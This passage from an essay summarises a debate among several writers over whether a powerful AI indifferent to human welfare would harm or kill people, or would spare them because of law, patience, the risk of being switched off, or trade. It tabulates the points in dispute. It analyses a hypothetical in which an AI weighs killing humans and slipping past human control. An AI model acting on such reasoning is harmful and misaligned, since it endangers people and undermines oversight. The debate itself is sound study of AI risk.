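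Another commenter thought that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already exist. This rule against harm could protect people even if the AI gave their welfare no weight.

### What each side would have to show

These writers disagree about different terms of the same rule, so a good argument on one point often leaves another dispute untouched.

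| Question | Main disagreement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Would an AI care about people at all, and about actual people? | Paul and Soares | The weight |
| Could law still restrain it? | Barnett and Dung | Power |
| Would a far-sighted AI be safer? | Thompson and Saklakov | Patience, and whether people can switch it off |
| Would people still have something it wanted to buy? | Thompson and Mohseni | Alternatives |

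Soares repeatedly told his critics that his post was only about an AI utterly indifferent to people. Evidence that AIs will care a little about people doesn't refute his claim about such an AI, though it makes the case he describes less likely to arise. To refute him, someone would have to show that an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare could still lose by killing them, or could gain more by leaving them alive.
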